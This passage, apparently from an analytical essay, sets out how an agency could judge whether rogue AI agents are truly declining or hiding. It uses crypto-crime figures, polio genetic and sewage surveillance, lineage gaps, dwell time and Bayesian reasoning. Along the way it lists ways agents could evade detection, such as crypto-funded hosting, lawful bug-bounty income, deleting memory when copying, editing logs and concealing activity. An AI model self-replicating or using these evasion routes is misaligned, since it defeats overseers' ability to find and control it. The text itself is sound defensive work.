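A rogue agent might never need to convert its cryptocurrency to ordinary money if its hosting company accepts cryptocurrency as payment. The company's payment records would then be the best place to look for it. An agent that spends $75 a day would appear there as a regular customer paying about $2,300 a month. But many of the company's human customers pay similar amounts, and some of them chose the company because it requires little information from customers.

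Other routes avoid businesses that check identities. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption organisation, reports that an international standard-setter is concerned about transfers made without an exchange between people who hold their own wallets. These transfers still appear on the blockchain, but no company can link them to a name. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, describes money laundering in *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* as a network of brokers, escrow services and settlement hubs, with no single cash-out event. When authorities disrupted such services in 2025, the business continued elsewhere under new names, so a fall in payments through one service may only mean that they have moved to another.

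Lawful income is a more basic obstacle. In a hypothetical scenario from Bollinger and colleagues, a rogue agent funds itself with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws. Because the payer is a respectable company and the work is real, an investigator who starts from known criminal addresses would have no reason to look at the agent's wallet, and estimates of illicit money would omit its income. Bollinger and colleagues say there is little research on the financial traces agents leave, and one of their interviewees warned against reading too much into blockchain records.

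The signal would also be tiny compared with payments from human crime. Addresses linked to illicit activity received at least $154 billion in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026), which summarises Chainalysis' figures. The $6.3 million that 230 agents would spend in a year is 0.004% of that. Fortune (2026) reports that illicit payments were less than 1% of all cryptocurrency transactions by value.

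The agents' payments could be nearly as hard to spot in a single wallet as in the total. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis' estimate that Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in 2025 through nearly 1,800 active wallets. That averages about $9 million per wallet, more than the 230 agents would spend together. If the agents used such a network, their payments would be a small part of the money passing through one wallet.

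Blockchain tracing could still help once the agency has captured an agent and its wallet. Without a wallet to start from, searching the whole ledger for rogue agents looks hopeless for a population of this size.

### Why the latest year looks low

Estimates of illicit cryptocurrency also show how a total can appear to fall when it is rising. Each year Chainalysis adds up what known illicit addresses received. Over the following year it identifies more of these addresses and adds what they received to the earlier total, so the newest total is less complete than the revised totals for earlier years.

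Chainalysis (2024) reported "a significant drop" in 2023, to $24.2 billion, after raising its figure for 2022 from $20.6 billion to $39.6 billion. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) then put 2023 at $46.1 billion and 2024 at $40.9 billion. This again looked like a drop, but the company warned that 2024 would probably turn out to be a record. Gizmodo reports that the figure for 2024 has since risen to $57.2 billion.

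| Year | First estimate | Estimate a year later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $20.6 billion | $39.6 billion | 92% |
| 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | 90% |
| 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | 40% |

Illicit income appeared to fall by 39% in 2023 and by 11% in 2024 because each year's first estimate was compared with an estimate for the previous year that had already had a year of upward revisions. When both years are measured a year after their first estimate, income rose by 16% in 2023 and by 24% in 2024. The first estimates also rise every year when compared with each other.

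Chainalysis sells blockchain-tracing tools and benefits from alarming totals, which is a reason for caution about the size of its figures. The revisions, however, follow from how the company produces its estimates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports that TRM Labs also raised its estimate for 2023, from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion. TRM Labs sells similar services, so it isn't a disinterested check. Transparency International U.S. sells no such product, but it relies on these two companies' numbers and says that no single estimate captures the scale precisely.

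Late discovery explains only part of the increase. The revision for 2022 also reflects a decision to broaden the total to include services in countries under sanctions. An agency that widened its definition of a rogue agent's wallet would likewise raise its past totals, and it should report that increase separately.

An agency that tracked payments from rogue agents' wallets would face the same delay. Chainalysis' record suggests that a first reported fall would have to exceed about 48% to be convincing, because the first estimate may later rise by 92%, which would erase any smaller fall. The 39% fall in 2023 was below that threshold.

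The agency could instead compare estimates of the same age, such as each month's total as it stood 30 days after the month ended. It would have to save its old estimates rather than overwrite them. The comparison also assumes that analysts put the same effort into identifying wallets each month.

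## How ancestry and environmental sampling reveal undetected spread

Every rogue agent that began as a copy had a parent, and the agency can check whether it found that parent. If it didn't, at least one earlier agent went undetected. Polio programmes use the same reasoning when they compare the genes of each new virus with those of earlier ones. They also test sewage for viruses that have made nobody visibly ill.

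### Polio in Nigeria

Polio spreads mostly unnoticed. Type 1, the last wild type found in Nigeria, paralyses only about one in 200 of the susceptible people it infects, according to *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*. Health workers look for children with sudden limp paralysis, which has several causes, and laboratories test their stool for the virus. Even if this search found every child paralysed by polio, it would miss nearly every infection.

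The number of wild polio cases found in Nigeria fell from 122 in 2012 to 53 in 2013, six in 2014 and none in the first seven months of 2015. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues, 2015) reported that the search for cases was exceeding its targets. Programmes aim to find at least two cases of paralysis from other causes per 100,000 children a year, as a sign that they would notice polio too. Nigeria was finding 13, and Borno, a north-eastern state with an armed insurgency, was finding 17. In September 2015 WHO took Nigeria off its list of countries where polio is endemic.

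The genetic data were less encouraging. Virologists compare the gene for VP1, a protein in the virus's outer shell. Where surveillance is good, a new virus usually differs from a known one in less than 1.5% of this gene. A larger difference means the virus passed through a chain of people nobody tested. Virologists call a virus with no close known ancestor an orphan.

| Year | Wild polio cases | Type 1 viruses sequenced | Viruses differing by 1.5% or more | Share |
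|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 122 | 103 | 10 | 10% |
| 2013 | 53 | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| 2014 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Two out of six is weak evidence of a trend, because a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in nine if the true share were still 10%. But even one orphan means that the search missed a chain of infections. Etsano and colleagues concluded that gaps in surveillance had persisted into 2014.

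Nigeria reported two new cases of wild poliovirus in Borno in August 2016, and two more followed in September. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the four viruses were only distantly related to each other. Their closest known relative was a virus last seen in Borno in 2013, so more than one line of descent had continued undetected.

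Accounts differ on the date of the closest relative. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* gives 2011. In the version of their report that WHO published, Nnadi and colleagues give 2011 in the summary and 2013 in the text. Both years are before Nigeria's last known case, in July 2014, so the Borno viruses were already missing from the records while the national count was falling. All six cases found in 2014 were in two other states.

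Health workers couldn't reach about half of Borno's settlements in the two years before the outbreak, and no polio work took place in areas that insurgents held. The programme found two of the four cases only after the children's families had left inaccessible areas. Borno's high rate of 17 per 100,000 measured the search only in places that health workers could reach.

*Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Bolu, Nnadi and colleagues, 2018) reports the same mismatch in 2016 and 2017, when Borno again far exceeded the target although 25 of its 27 districts contained settlements that nobody could search. Analysts used satellite images to estimate that polio teams had not reached 130,000 to 210,000 of the 469,000 young children living in inaccessible areas. The agency could likewise estimate how many machines belong to companies that share no data with it, even if it has found no agents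 on them.

### The mutation clock

The 1.5% threshold works because poliovirus mutates at a fairly steady rate, changing about 1% of the VP1 gene each year. A difference of 1.5%, or about 14 of the gene's 900 letters, therefore corresponds to roughly 18 months of spread.

A sewage sample taken in Borno in March 2016 contained a virus descended from the live virus in oral polio vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyse. CDC, the US public health agency, reports that this virus differed from its closest known relative by 20 genetic letters, or 2.2% of the gene. That many mutations take about two years to accumulate, and laboratories had last found the lineage in 2014, in a neighbouring state.

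The genetic difference between two viruses includes the mutations on both lines since they split. Suppose two viruses differ by 3% and health workers collected them a year apart. If the newer one descended from the older, they should differ by only 1%, which is one year of mutations. The other 2% is a year of mutations on each line before the older sample was collected. The lines therefore split a year before that sample, and the newer virus's line went unsampled for two years. A programme can find a gap like this even if it sampled a related virus in the meantime.

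The share of orphans can grow without the search getting worse. As suppression succeeds, each chain gets smaller and paralyses people less often, so orphans become more common even if detectability stays the same. A chain with 100 new infections a month paralyses someone about every two months, while a chain with ten does so about every 20 months, which is long enough to cross the threshold. Shrinking chains could explain Nigeria's figures, and so could selective removal, if the programme had cleared the well-monitored areas first.

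### Twenty-three months without a case

In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly the lack of detections in Nigeria indicated that the virus was gone. If one district still had a low level of infection, the country's surveillance had only a 5% to 9% chance of detecting it in a given month. At 7% a month, a surviving virus would escape detection for 23 months about 19% of the time. If the virus was initially assumed to have a 50% chance of being gone, 23 months without a detection would raise that probability to about 84%. The full model, which also allows for changes in surveillance and for infection from abroad, gives 85%.

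Nightingale and colleagues regard 85% as consistent with the virus's return, but 50% would have been consistent too, so this single outcome can hardly test the estimate. The estimate may also be too high. In the model, high rates of reported paralysis count as evidence of a good search, but those rates stayed high in districts where conflict had cut off many people. The model also assumes that case-finding and sewage testing are independent, although an insurgency can disrupt both.

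By August 2020, when officials certified Nigeria free of wild polio, the model's probability had reached 98%. Surveillance had improved only slightly, to between 6% and 12% a month, so most of the extra confidence came from waiting twice as long.

### Sewage in Israel

In April 2013, routine sewage samples from two cities in southern Israel contained wild poliovirus, 11 years after WHO declared the country polio-free. *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign* reports that by September laboratories had found the virus in 87 of 220 samples. *Lessons learned from the 2009–2010 H1N1 outbreak* records no case of paralysis linked to the outbreak, so a count of cases alone would have missed it.

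The vaccine explains the difference. Between 90% and 95% of people in the affected region had been vaccinated, and Israel had switched to an inactivated vaccine in 2004. The inactivated vaccine protects people from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus multiplying in the gut and passing into sewage. *Environmental Surveillance for Poliovirus and Other Enteroviruses* cites an assumption that searching for paralysed patients would have detected only one in 7,000 infections there.

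The vaccine had weakened the detector by preventing the harm it relied on. Defenders could weaken their own detection in the same way. If firewalls start to block the attacks that rogue agents launch from hijacked machines, fewer victims will send abuse reports, even though every agent is still running.

Sewage and case counts can also disagree about a trend. *The role of supplementary environmental surveillance to complement acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* reports that in Pakistan the number of type 1 viruses from paralysed patients and their contacts fell 71% between 2011 and 2012, from 210 to 60, while the number from sewage fell 41%, from 370 to 219. In 2013 the number from patients and contacts rose to 91, while the number from sewage fell again, to 172. The sewage totals depend on how much sewage the laboratories tested, so they don't measure how many people were infected, but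 they are a reason to doubt that infections had fallen by 71%.

Sewage testing can also miss spread. Nigeria tested sewage throughout the 23 months when the virus spread undetected, but found no wild poliovirus. On average, only about 3% of a district's people lived near an active sampling site. Nightingale and colleagues estimate that sewage testing had a 96% chance of detecting infection each month in districts where sites covered more than a tenth of the population, but the average monthly chance across all districts was 2.6%.

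### What agents shed

Testing sewage is useful because infected people shed the virus whether or not they fall ill, and because one sample can contain waste from tens of thousands of people. Inspecting machines one at a time lacks the second advantage. If one machine in 100,000 hosts a rogue agent, an agency that inspects 1,000 machines at random has about a 1% chance of finding an agent.

The agency therefore needs pooled records that agents add to in the course of ordinary work. Logs of domain-name lookups might work, as might download records from sites that distribute software and AI models. The urlquery scans that Cable and colleagues searched are a real example, because agents appeared in them by using the service, without anyone having to report damage. Such records would miss an agent that used no shared service, just as sewage samples miss a person whose home has no sewer connection.

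A positive sample shows that agents are present but not how many. The number of positive samples also depends on search effort. After the first finds in Israel, for example, the country moved from monthly to weekly sampling and added sites.

Samples are more informative if they carry evidence of ancestry. *Emergence of genetically linked vaccine-originated poliovirus type 2* describes sewage from three separate parts of the Jerusalem region in 2022. The viruses were related, and later ones had more mutations, which pointed to continuing spread. A log entry could carry evidence of agents' ancestry if it included a distinctive phrase from their instructions or a key they inherited.

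### Placing an agent in a family tree

A captured agent may hold instructions, a memory file, modified weights, access keys and timestamps. If its memory file matches another agent's for the first 400 entries and then diverges, their last common ancestor had probably written 400 entries when the two lines split. If each copy also creates its own key and keeps its ancestors' keys, the agency can count the generations. An agent six generations from its nearest known ancestor has five unseen intermediates, which make up its lineage gap.

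Five is the minimum number of agents missed. If the known ancestor and all its descendants made two copies each, those five generations contained 62 agents. Some or all of them may have shut down since, so the gap is evidence about past detection rather than the present population. The gap could also have formed quickly, since Guan and colleagues' worm reached seven generations within a week.

Lineage gaps can also give a rough estimate of detectability. Suppose the agency had the same probability P of finding each ancestor by now, independently of the others. Working back from a captured agent, the chance of passing exactly k missing ancestors before reaching a known one is

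(1 − P)ᵏ × P

When several agents have been captured, the best estimate of P is the number of known ancestors reached divided by the total number of ancestors checked, including missing ones. If ten separate lines, each traced back to a known ancestor, contain ten missing ancestors in total, P is about 50% (10/20). If ten later lines contain 50, P is about 17% (10/60). These gaps are counted in generations, so unlike polio gaps, which are measured in months, they don't grow merely because the population shrinks.

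This estimate has a survivorship bias because agents that defenders remove before they copy themselves never become ancestors. Ancestors are therefore harder to find than the average agent, and P will be too low for the population as a whole. Recent ancestors have also had less time to be found.

Ancestry is harder to infer from modified weights than from keys. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defines the task of determining which model came from which by comparing their weights. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) attempt this without the weights, by measuring the probability each model assigns to certain texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit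 much of that increase.

Ogawa and colleagues tested their main method on 25 family trees of seven or nine models. It identified the correct parent for 74% of models when the researchers used the actual training examples and for 56% when they used similar ones. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the smaller trees. An agency would probably do worse than the researchers, because the method requires a list of every task the models were trained on.

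Ogawa and colleagues also assume that no intermediate model is missing, but the agency is trying to find out whether any are. The method must choose each parent from the models it has, so it would attach a model whose parent is missing to the wrong parent instead of revealing the gap. *PhyloLM* (2024), which compares models' outputs, has a related problem because its trees place every model at the tip of a branch, even one that is the ancestor of others.

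The measurements could still help reveal a missing generation. A model one step from its parent should have improved on one task. If a captured model has improved on two since its nearest known relative, a generation may have gone undetected, although someone could also have trained the model on both tasks at once.

### Copies without a clock

Poliovirus accumulates copying errors as it spreads, so its genome can be used to estimate how long a lineage has been circulating. An AI agent's weights can be identical after one copy or 100, so they can't be used to count generations. Memory files grow with activity rather than time, and 1,000 entries could represent one busy week or a quiet year. An agent that deletes its memory whenever it copies itself would look new, however old its lineage was. A short lineage gap is therefore only weak evidence against long undetected spread.

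Unlike a virus, which can't forge its genome, an agent may be able to edit its own records. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates computer break-ins, describes human intruders who delete logs and alter the dates on files. The agency should give more weight to records that an agent couldn't reach, such as a cloud provider's record of when it opened an account.

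A newly escaped agent can also look like part of an old rogue lineage. Suppose a company lawfully ran an agent for eight months, the agent replaced itself five times in that period, and the sixth version escaped yesterday. Its memory and keys would point to five unseen ancestors, but only the company's records would show that none of them was rogue.

The missing ancestors may have been outside the area that the agency searches. *Surveillance Systems to Track Progress Toward Global Polio Eradication* traces Israel's virus to Pakistan and links it closely to viruses found in Cairo sewage in December 2012. In Borno, by contrast, the virus's nearest relative came from the same state, so undetected local spread was the more likely explanation.

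### Age at detection

Age at detection is how long an agent had been running without authorisation when defenders found it. Security companies publish a similar figure, called dwell time, for human intruders. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations the median was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Fixed Intel, a security news site, reports 146 days for 2015, so dwell time has fallen steeply over the long term.

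The median dwell time covers only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated, so it can fall while the number of hidden intruders grows. Suppose 1,000 conspicuous agents appear each year and the agency finds all of them, at a median age of 20 days in the first year, ten in the second and five in the third. Another 100 inconspicuous agents appear each year, and the agency finds 5% of those present. By the end of the third year, about 270 inconspicuous agents are still running, up from 95 at the end of the first. The agency found only 14 inconspicuous agents in the third year, too few to affect a median based on more than 1,000 captures.

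The ages of captured agents are also misleadingly low early in a campaign. In the two-type example, the agency finds 2% of inconspicuous agents a month, so half of them would still be undetected after 34 months. But if the first agents appeared a year ago, none can be more than a year old when captured.

Changes in the kind of intrusion can move the median too. In ransomware cases, attackers told the victim about the break-in 44% of the time, usually to demand payment, so more ransomware would tend to lower the median even if detection didn't improve. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans working under cover as IT staff, two categories with a median of 122 days each. In *M-Trends 2026*, the company's announcement of the report, Kutscher (2026) says the rise probably reflects intruders' growing skill at evading defences. The median alone can't distinguish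 a change in the mix of cases from a change in intruders' behaviour, and it would also rise if defenders got better at finding old intrusions.

The average age of the agents found also depends on how fast they copy themselves. If copying stopped in January, every agent found in June would be at least five months old, so a rising average age can be a sign that suppression is working. Most agents in a fast-growing population are young, so a falling average may mean that copying has sped up.

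Individual ages are more useful than the median because they let the agency correct its past counts. Suppose it found 30 agents in March, and later captures show that another 45 were already running then. At least 75 agents existed in March, so the agency found at most 40% of them. Further captures can only lower that limit, if the dates are right. The limit for last month will be much too high because agents are usually discovered after a delay.

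The calculation also requires records that go back far enough. In Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives intruders continuing access, the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, while organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. An investigator who dated such an intrusion from the oldest surviving log entry would underestimate its age by about 300 days.

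## Weighing the signals together

The agency may have half a dozen signals besides the count, and they won't always point to the same conclusion. For example, its staff might find as many test agents as they did in January while the amount of unexplained computing hasn't fallen. To weigh such signals, the agency has to know which ones to expect from each possible cause of a falling count.

The table shows the five causes one at a time, with everything else unchanged. "Hidden agents" in the last column means agents that the search misses because of displacement, selective removal or concealment. A "No" means that the signal does not distinguish these causes from a real decline.

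| Signal | Real decline | Less searching | Displacement | Selective removal | Adaptive concealment | Separates a real decline from hidden agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count per unit of effort | Falls | Steady | Falls | Falls | Falls | No |
| Overlap between channels | Steady | Falls if one channel searches less | Steady if agents leave both channels' view | Falls if the channels share a blind spot | Falls, unless agents vanish from both channels | Partly |
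| Recovery of planted agents | Steady | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | No |
| Honeypot contacts | Fall | Steady | Fall, unless the new location has honeypots | Fall | Fall if agents probe less or recognise decoys | No |
| Unexplained compute | Falls | Steady | Falls at the old location, rises at the new one | Falls by less than the count | Steady, unless agents compute less | Yes, where someone measures it |
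| Money flows | Fall | Steady | Steady, but to new payees | Fall by less than the count | Steady, unless agents switch wallets | Only after analysts have had time to identify wallets |
| Lineage gaps | Steady | Lengthen | Lengthen if descendants return | Lengthen if copies inherit stealth | Lengthen | Yes, if the agency still captures some agents |

The three signals marked "No" are still worth collecting, because they can show whether the agency has merely searched less.

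Selective removal and adaptive concealment predict much the same thing in most rows. But whether to keep searching often depends less on the difference between them than on whether many agents remain.

### An invented example

Few of the table's predictions are certain, so the agency needs a way to combine evidence that is only more probable under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule does this by multiplication:

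new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Suppose the agency initially thinks a real decline and concealment are equally likely. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if agents declined | Probability if agents concealed themselves | Likelihood ratio | Odds of concealment to decline |
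|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 |
| The count fell | Equal | Equal | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Channel overlap stayed steady | 80% | 40% | 2 in favour of decline | 1 to 2 |
| Unexplained compute stayed flat | 20% | 60% | 3 in favour of concealment | 3 to 2 |
| Lineage gaps lengthened | 10% | 40% | 4 in favour of concealment | 6 to 1 |

Odds of 6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. The fall in the count does not change the odds, because both explanations predict it equally well. A steeper fall would not change them either if both explanations predicted it equally well.

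The starting odds matter as much as any of the evidence. If the evidence multiplies the odds of concealment by six, an analyst who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would end at 6 to 9, or 40%.

The likelihood ratios are harder to defend, because nobody has measured them for rogue agents. Bollinger and colleagues come closest with a table rating 12 observable traces as high, medium or low in detection value. They rate signs of unexpected replication as high, for example, and round-the-clock activity as low because it is easy to mimic. They say they couldn't validate their methods on real incidents, because nobody has confirmed any. An agency could do somewhat better by releasing test agents with instructions to hide and recording how often each signal changes.

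However, rough ratios may be good enough. In the example, compute and lineage together favour concealment by a factor of 12, which would have to fall to 2 before the odds were even again.

### Two signals from one source

The agency can multiply 3 by 4 only if the two signals are independent under each explanation, and they might not be. Suppose one cloud provider supplies both the compute totals and the account records the agency uses to trace ancestors, and the provider has lost a batch of logs. That single fault could produce both signals, because lawful jobs in the batch would look unexplained and ancestors the agency had already found could look missing.

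The correct calculation multiplies the likelihood ratio for the first signal by the ratio for the second *given the first*. If the combined ratio is only 4, the lineage gaps multiply the odds by just 4/3 once the agency has accounted for the flat compute. The final odds of concealment are then 1/2 × 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67% instead of 86%.

Investigators had to make the same kind of correction when they looked for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sent out sound underwater. Searchers on two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they later worked out the weight of this silence as evidence.

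Stone and colleagues estimated from earlier crashes that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving, and they gave the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one, so silence would reduce the odds that the wreck lay in the searched area by a factor of nearly 13. If whatever destroyed one beacon would also destroy the other, the chance was only 72%, and silence would reduce the odds by a factor of 3.6. They gave more weight to dependence and used a figure of 77%.

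That was still too high, because both beacons had apparently failed. When French investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. Searchers found it in April 2011 after a week of looking, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would never have found it if they had ruled out that area as already searched.

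### Whether a hidden population can explain any silence

A sceptic may object that no search could disprove the concealment hypothesis, because the agency would conclude that agents exist whether or not it found any. If it found none, it would assume they were hiding well. Someone who reasons this way could justify searching forever.

An analyst can't correctly treat both finding a trace and not finding it as evidence that rogue agents are hiding. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* notes that the probability of a hypothesis before a search is a weighted average of its probabilities after a find and after no find. If one result would raise the probability, the other must lower it. Suppose concealment has a 50% chance, and a search would turn up a certain trace 70% of the time if agents were hiding and 10% of the time, by false alarm, if they weren't. Finding the trace raises the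 probability of concealment to 88%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 25%.

Anyone who proposes a hidden population should therefore say in advance roughly how large it is, where it runs and what traces it should leave. Animal-health researchers do something similar. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimates the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*. For each animal population surveyed, the researchers specified a "design prevalence", the level of infection against which they would judge the surveys. Negative results are then evidence against infection at that level or above, and weaker evidence against rarer infection.

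Analysts at the agency with odds of 6 to 1 say that at least 200 agents are running in customers' accounts at certain cloud companies. They agree that an audit of those accounts would have a 70% chance of finding at least one. If three independent audits find nothing, and false alarms are negligible, the probability of concealment changes as follows.

| Failed audits | If each had a 70% chance of success | If each had a 5% chance of success |
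|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 1 | 64% | 85% |
| 2 | 35% | 84% |
| 3 | 14% | 84% |

The 70% has to come from a test, or people will just dispute that number instead. The Air France search got such a test by luck when its sonar picked up objects as small as oil drums on the ocean floor, which confirmed that the sonar was working. Stone and colleagues had less confidence in the aircraft and ships that had looked for floating debris for almost six days without finding any. They put the probability that this search had been ineffective, for reasons they didn't know, at 70%. With an allowance that large, even a search that should have been certain to succeed can reduce the odds that the target is there by a factor of at most 1.4 when it fails. An agency that has never tested its audits with planted agents should probably make a similar allowance.

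Failed searches can't refute the claim that hidden agents leave no trace at all, but they provide little support for it either. Suppose the agency initially assigns 50% to a real decline, 45% to hidden agents that leave traces, and 5% to hidden agents that leave none. However many searches fail, the probability of traceless agents can't rise above 5/55, or about 9%, because failed searches are just as likely after a real decline. Supporters of the claim also can't cite the flat compute or the lineage gaps as evidence, because those are traces.

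The agency can never reduce the probability of a hidden population to zero. Whether a remaining chance of a few percent justifies more searching depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### What each mistake costs

*Declaring eradication of invasive species* (2009) describes two mistakes that managers of a pest or weed can make. They may declare success too early, which can let the species spread undetected and do great damage, or they may keep surveying after it has gone, which wastes money.

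For the agency, standing down could mean cutting its search to a small team that can control the few agents left after a real decline, but not a large hidden population. Let P be the probability of a large hidden population, C the cost of keeping the full search for another six months, and L the harm that the full search would prevent if that population exists. The full search is worth its cost if P × L is greater than C, or

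P > C / L

If the search costs $2 million, the threshold depends on L as follows.

| Harm the search would prevent (L) | Keep searching if P exceeds | P = 86% | P = 67% | P = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 80% | Search | Stand down | Stand down |
| $10 million | 20% | Search | Search | Stand down |
| $100 million | 2% | Search | Search | Search |

The argument over whether two signals shared a data source lowered P from 86% to 67%. This affects the decision only if L is $2.5 million. If L is $100 million, the agency should keep searching even after three good audits have failed, so its analysts don't need to spend time working out the exact likelihood ratios.

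L includes only the harm that this search would prevent, so counting all the harm that hidden agents might do overestimates it. A search that finds 2% of inconspicuous agents a month will find about 11% of them in six months, so it may prevent very little harm even if the population is dangerous. Evidence of concealment is therefore a poor reason to extend the search that the agents are evading, and a much better reason to spend the $2 million on a different detector.

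Searching indefinitely can disrupt operations as well as cost money in salaries. In 2021, after intruders got into federal networks through software from the company SolarWinds, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. CISA warned that removing the intruders would require disconnecting a network from the internet for three to five days.

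*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers catastrophic incidents in which governments shut down data centres, networks or even power supplies to contain an AI system. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting these measures before neutralising the threat would roughly restore the conditions that made them necessary, while keeping them indefinitely would be safe but extremely costly. A contained system would probably stay quiet, so people would be tempted to reconnect everything. He therefore wants governments to keep each measure against a hostile system until they have verified that the threat is gone. His framework does not cover how to verify this, which is difficult when the only evidence is a lack of observed activity.

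Some measures are much more burdensome than others, so one threshold can't serve for all of them. An agency might unblock a network once P falls below 30%, end its full search at 10% and leave its honeypots running even at 1%. Keeping the less burdensome monitoring in place also reduces the harm from standing down too early, since a recovering population would have less time to grow before someone noticed.

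### Published rules for scaling back

Public-health agencies regularly have to make this decision. WHO usually declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, counted from the recovery or burial of the last known patient. That is twice the longest incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms. *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) lists rules for other diseases, such as seven weeks without a case for cholera in South Sudan and six months for yellow fever in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For meningitis in Nigeria, weekly cases only had to stay below an alert threshold for eight weeks. This rule is the closest to suppression because it tolerates some remaining cases, but it relies directly on the case count.

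Djaafara and colleagues simulated Ebola outbreaks in which health workers missed some cases, and concluded that the 42-day wait before declaring an outbreak over is too short and too sensitive to under-reporting. In 2015 and 2016, officials prematurely declared the end of Liberia's outbreak three times. Djaafara and colleagues recommend a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient's symptoms began, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance before the official declaration. In most of their scenarios, this gave more than 95% confidence that the outbreak had ended.

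Better detection can justify a shorter wait before declaring an outbreak over. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* suggests that fewer than 42 days might have been enough for the Ebola outbreak in Likati, Democratic Republic of the Congo, because health workers had traced patients' contacts intensively. But for the day just before the second Likati case appeared, the same method gave a 96% probability that the outbreak was over. It gave 98% at the same point in a Nipah virus outbreak in Bangladesh. These could be unlikely events, or the model's assumptions could be wrong. Survivorship bias may also contribute, since an outbreak that ended with its first patient is less likely to become a case study.

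An agency can't apply Ebola's 42-day rule directly to rogue AI agents, because the rule relies on a rough upper limit to the incubation period, and an agent can sit idle for as long as its machine keeps running.

Ecologists have tried to do without such a limit. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* infers whether a species is still present from the pattern of past sightings, because its detectability is often hard to estimate. The simplest version of this idea assumes that sightings of a surviving population arrive at a constant average rate. If the agency made ten detections in six months and none in the next three, the chance of all ten falling in the first six months would be (6/9)¹⁰, or about 2%. This is strong evidence that the agents have gone only if they haven't started hiding, which the calculation can't rule out because it assumes a constant rate.

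Guidance for computer intrusions relies less on waiting times. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) requires defenders who have removed an intruder to keep looking for signs of re-entry or new methods of access. If they find any, they contain the activity and return to analysing how far the intrusion reached. The playbook also advises advanced security teams to imitate the intruder's techniques to check that their new defences detect them, which is close to releasing planted test agents. CISA then reviews the results before closing the case and may ask for more data or work.

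After the SolarWinds intrusions, CISA called for "extended vigilance" because the intruders had shown extreme patience. It also told federal agencies to give their leaders an assessment of the remaining risk before reconnecting to the internet. An agency deciding whether to scale back its search for rogue agents could likewise give its leaders P and the likelihood ratios behind it, so they could see which assumption they were relying on.
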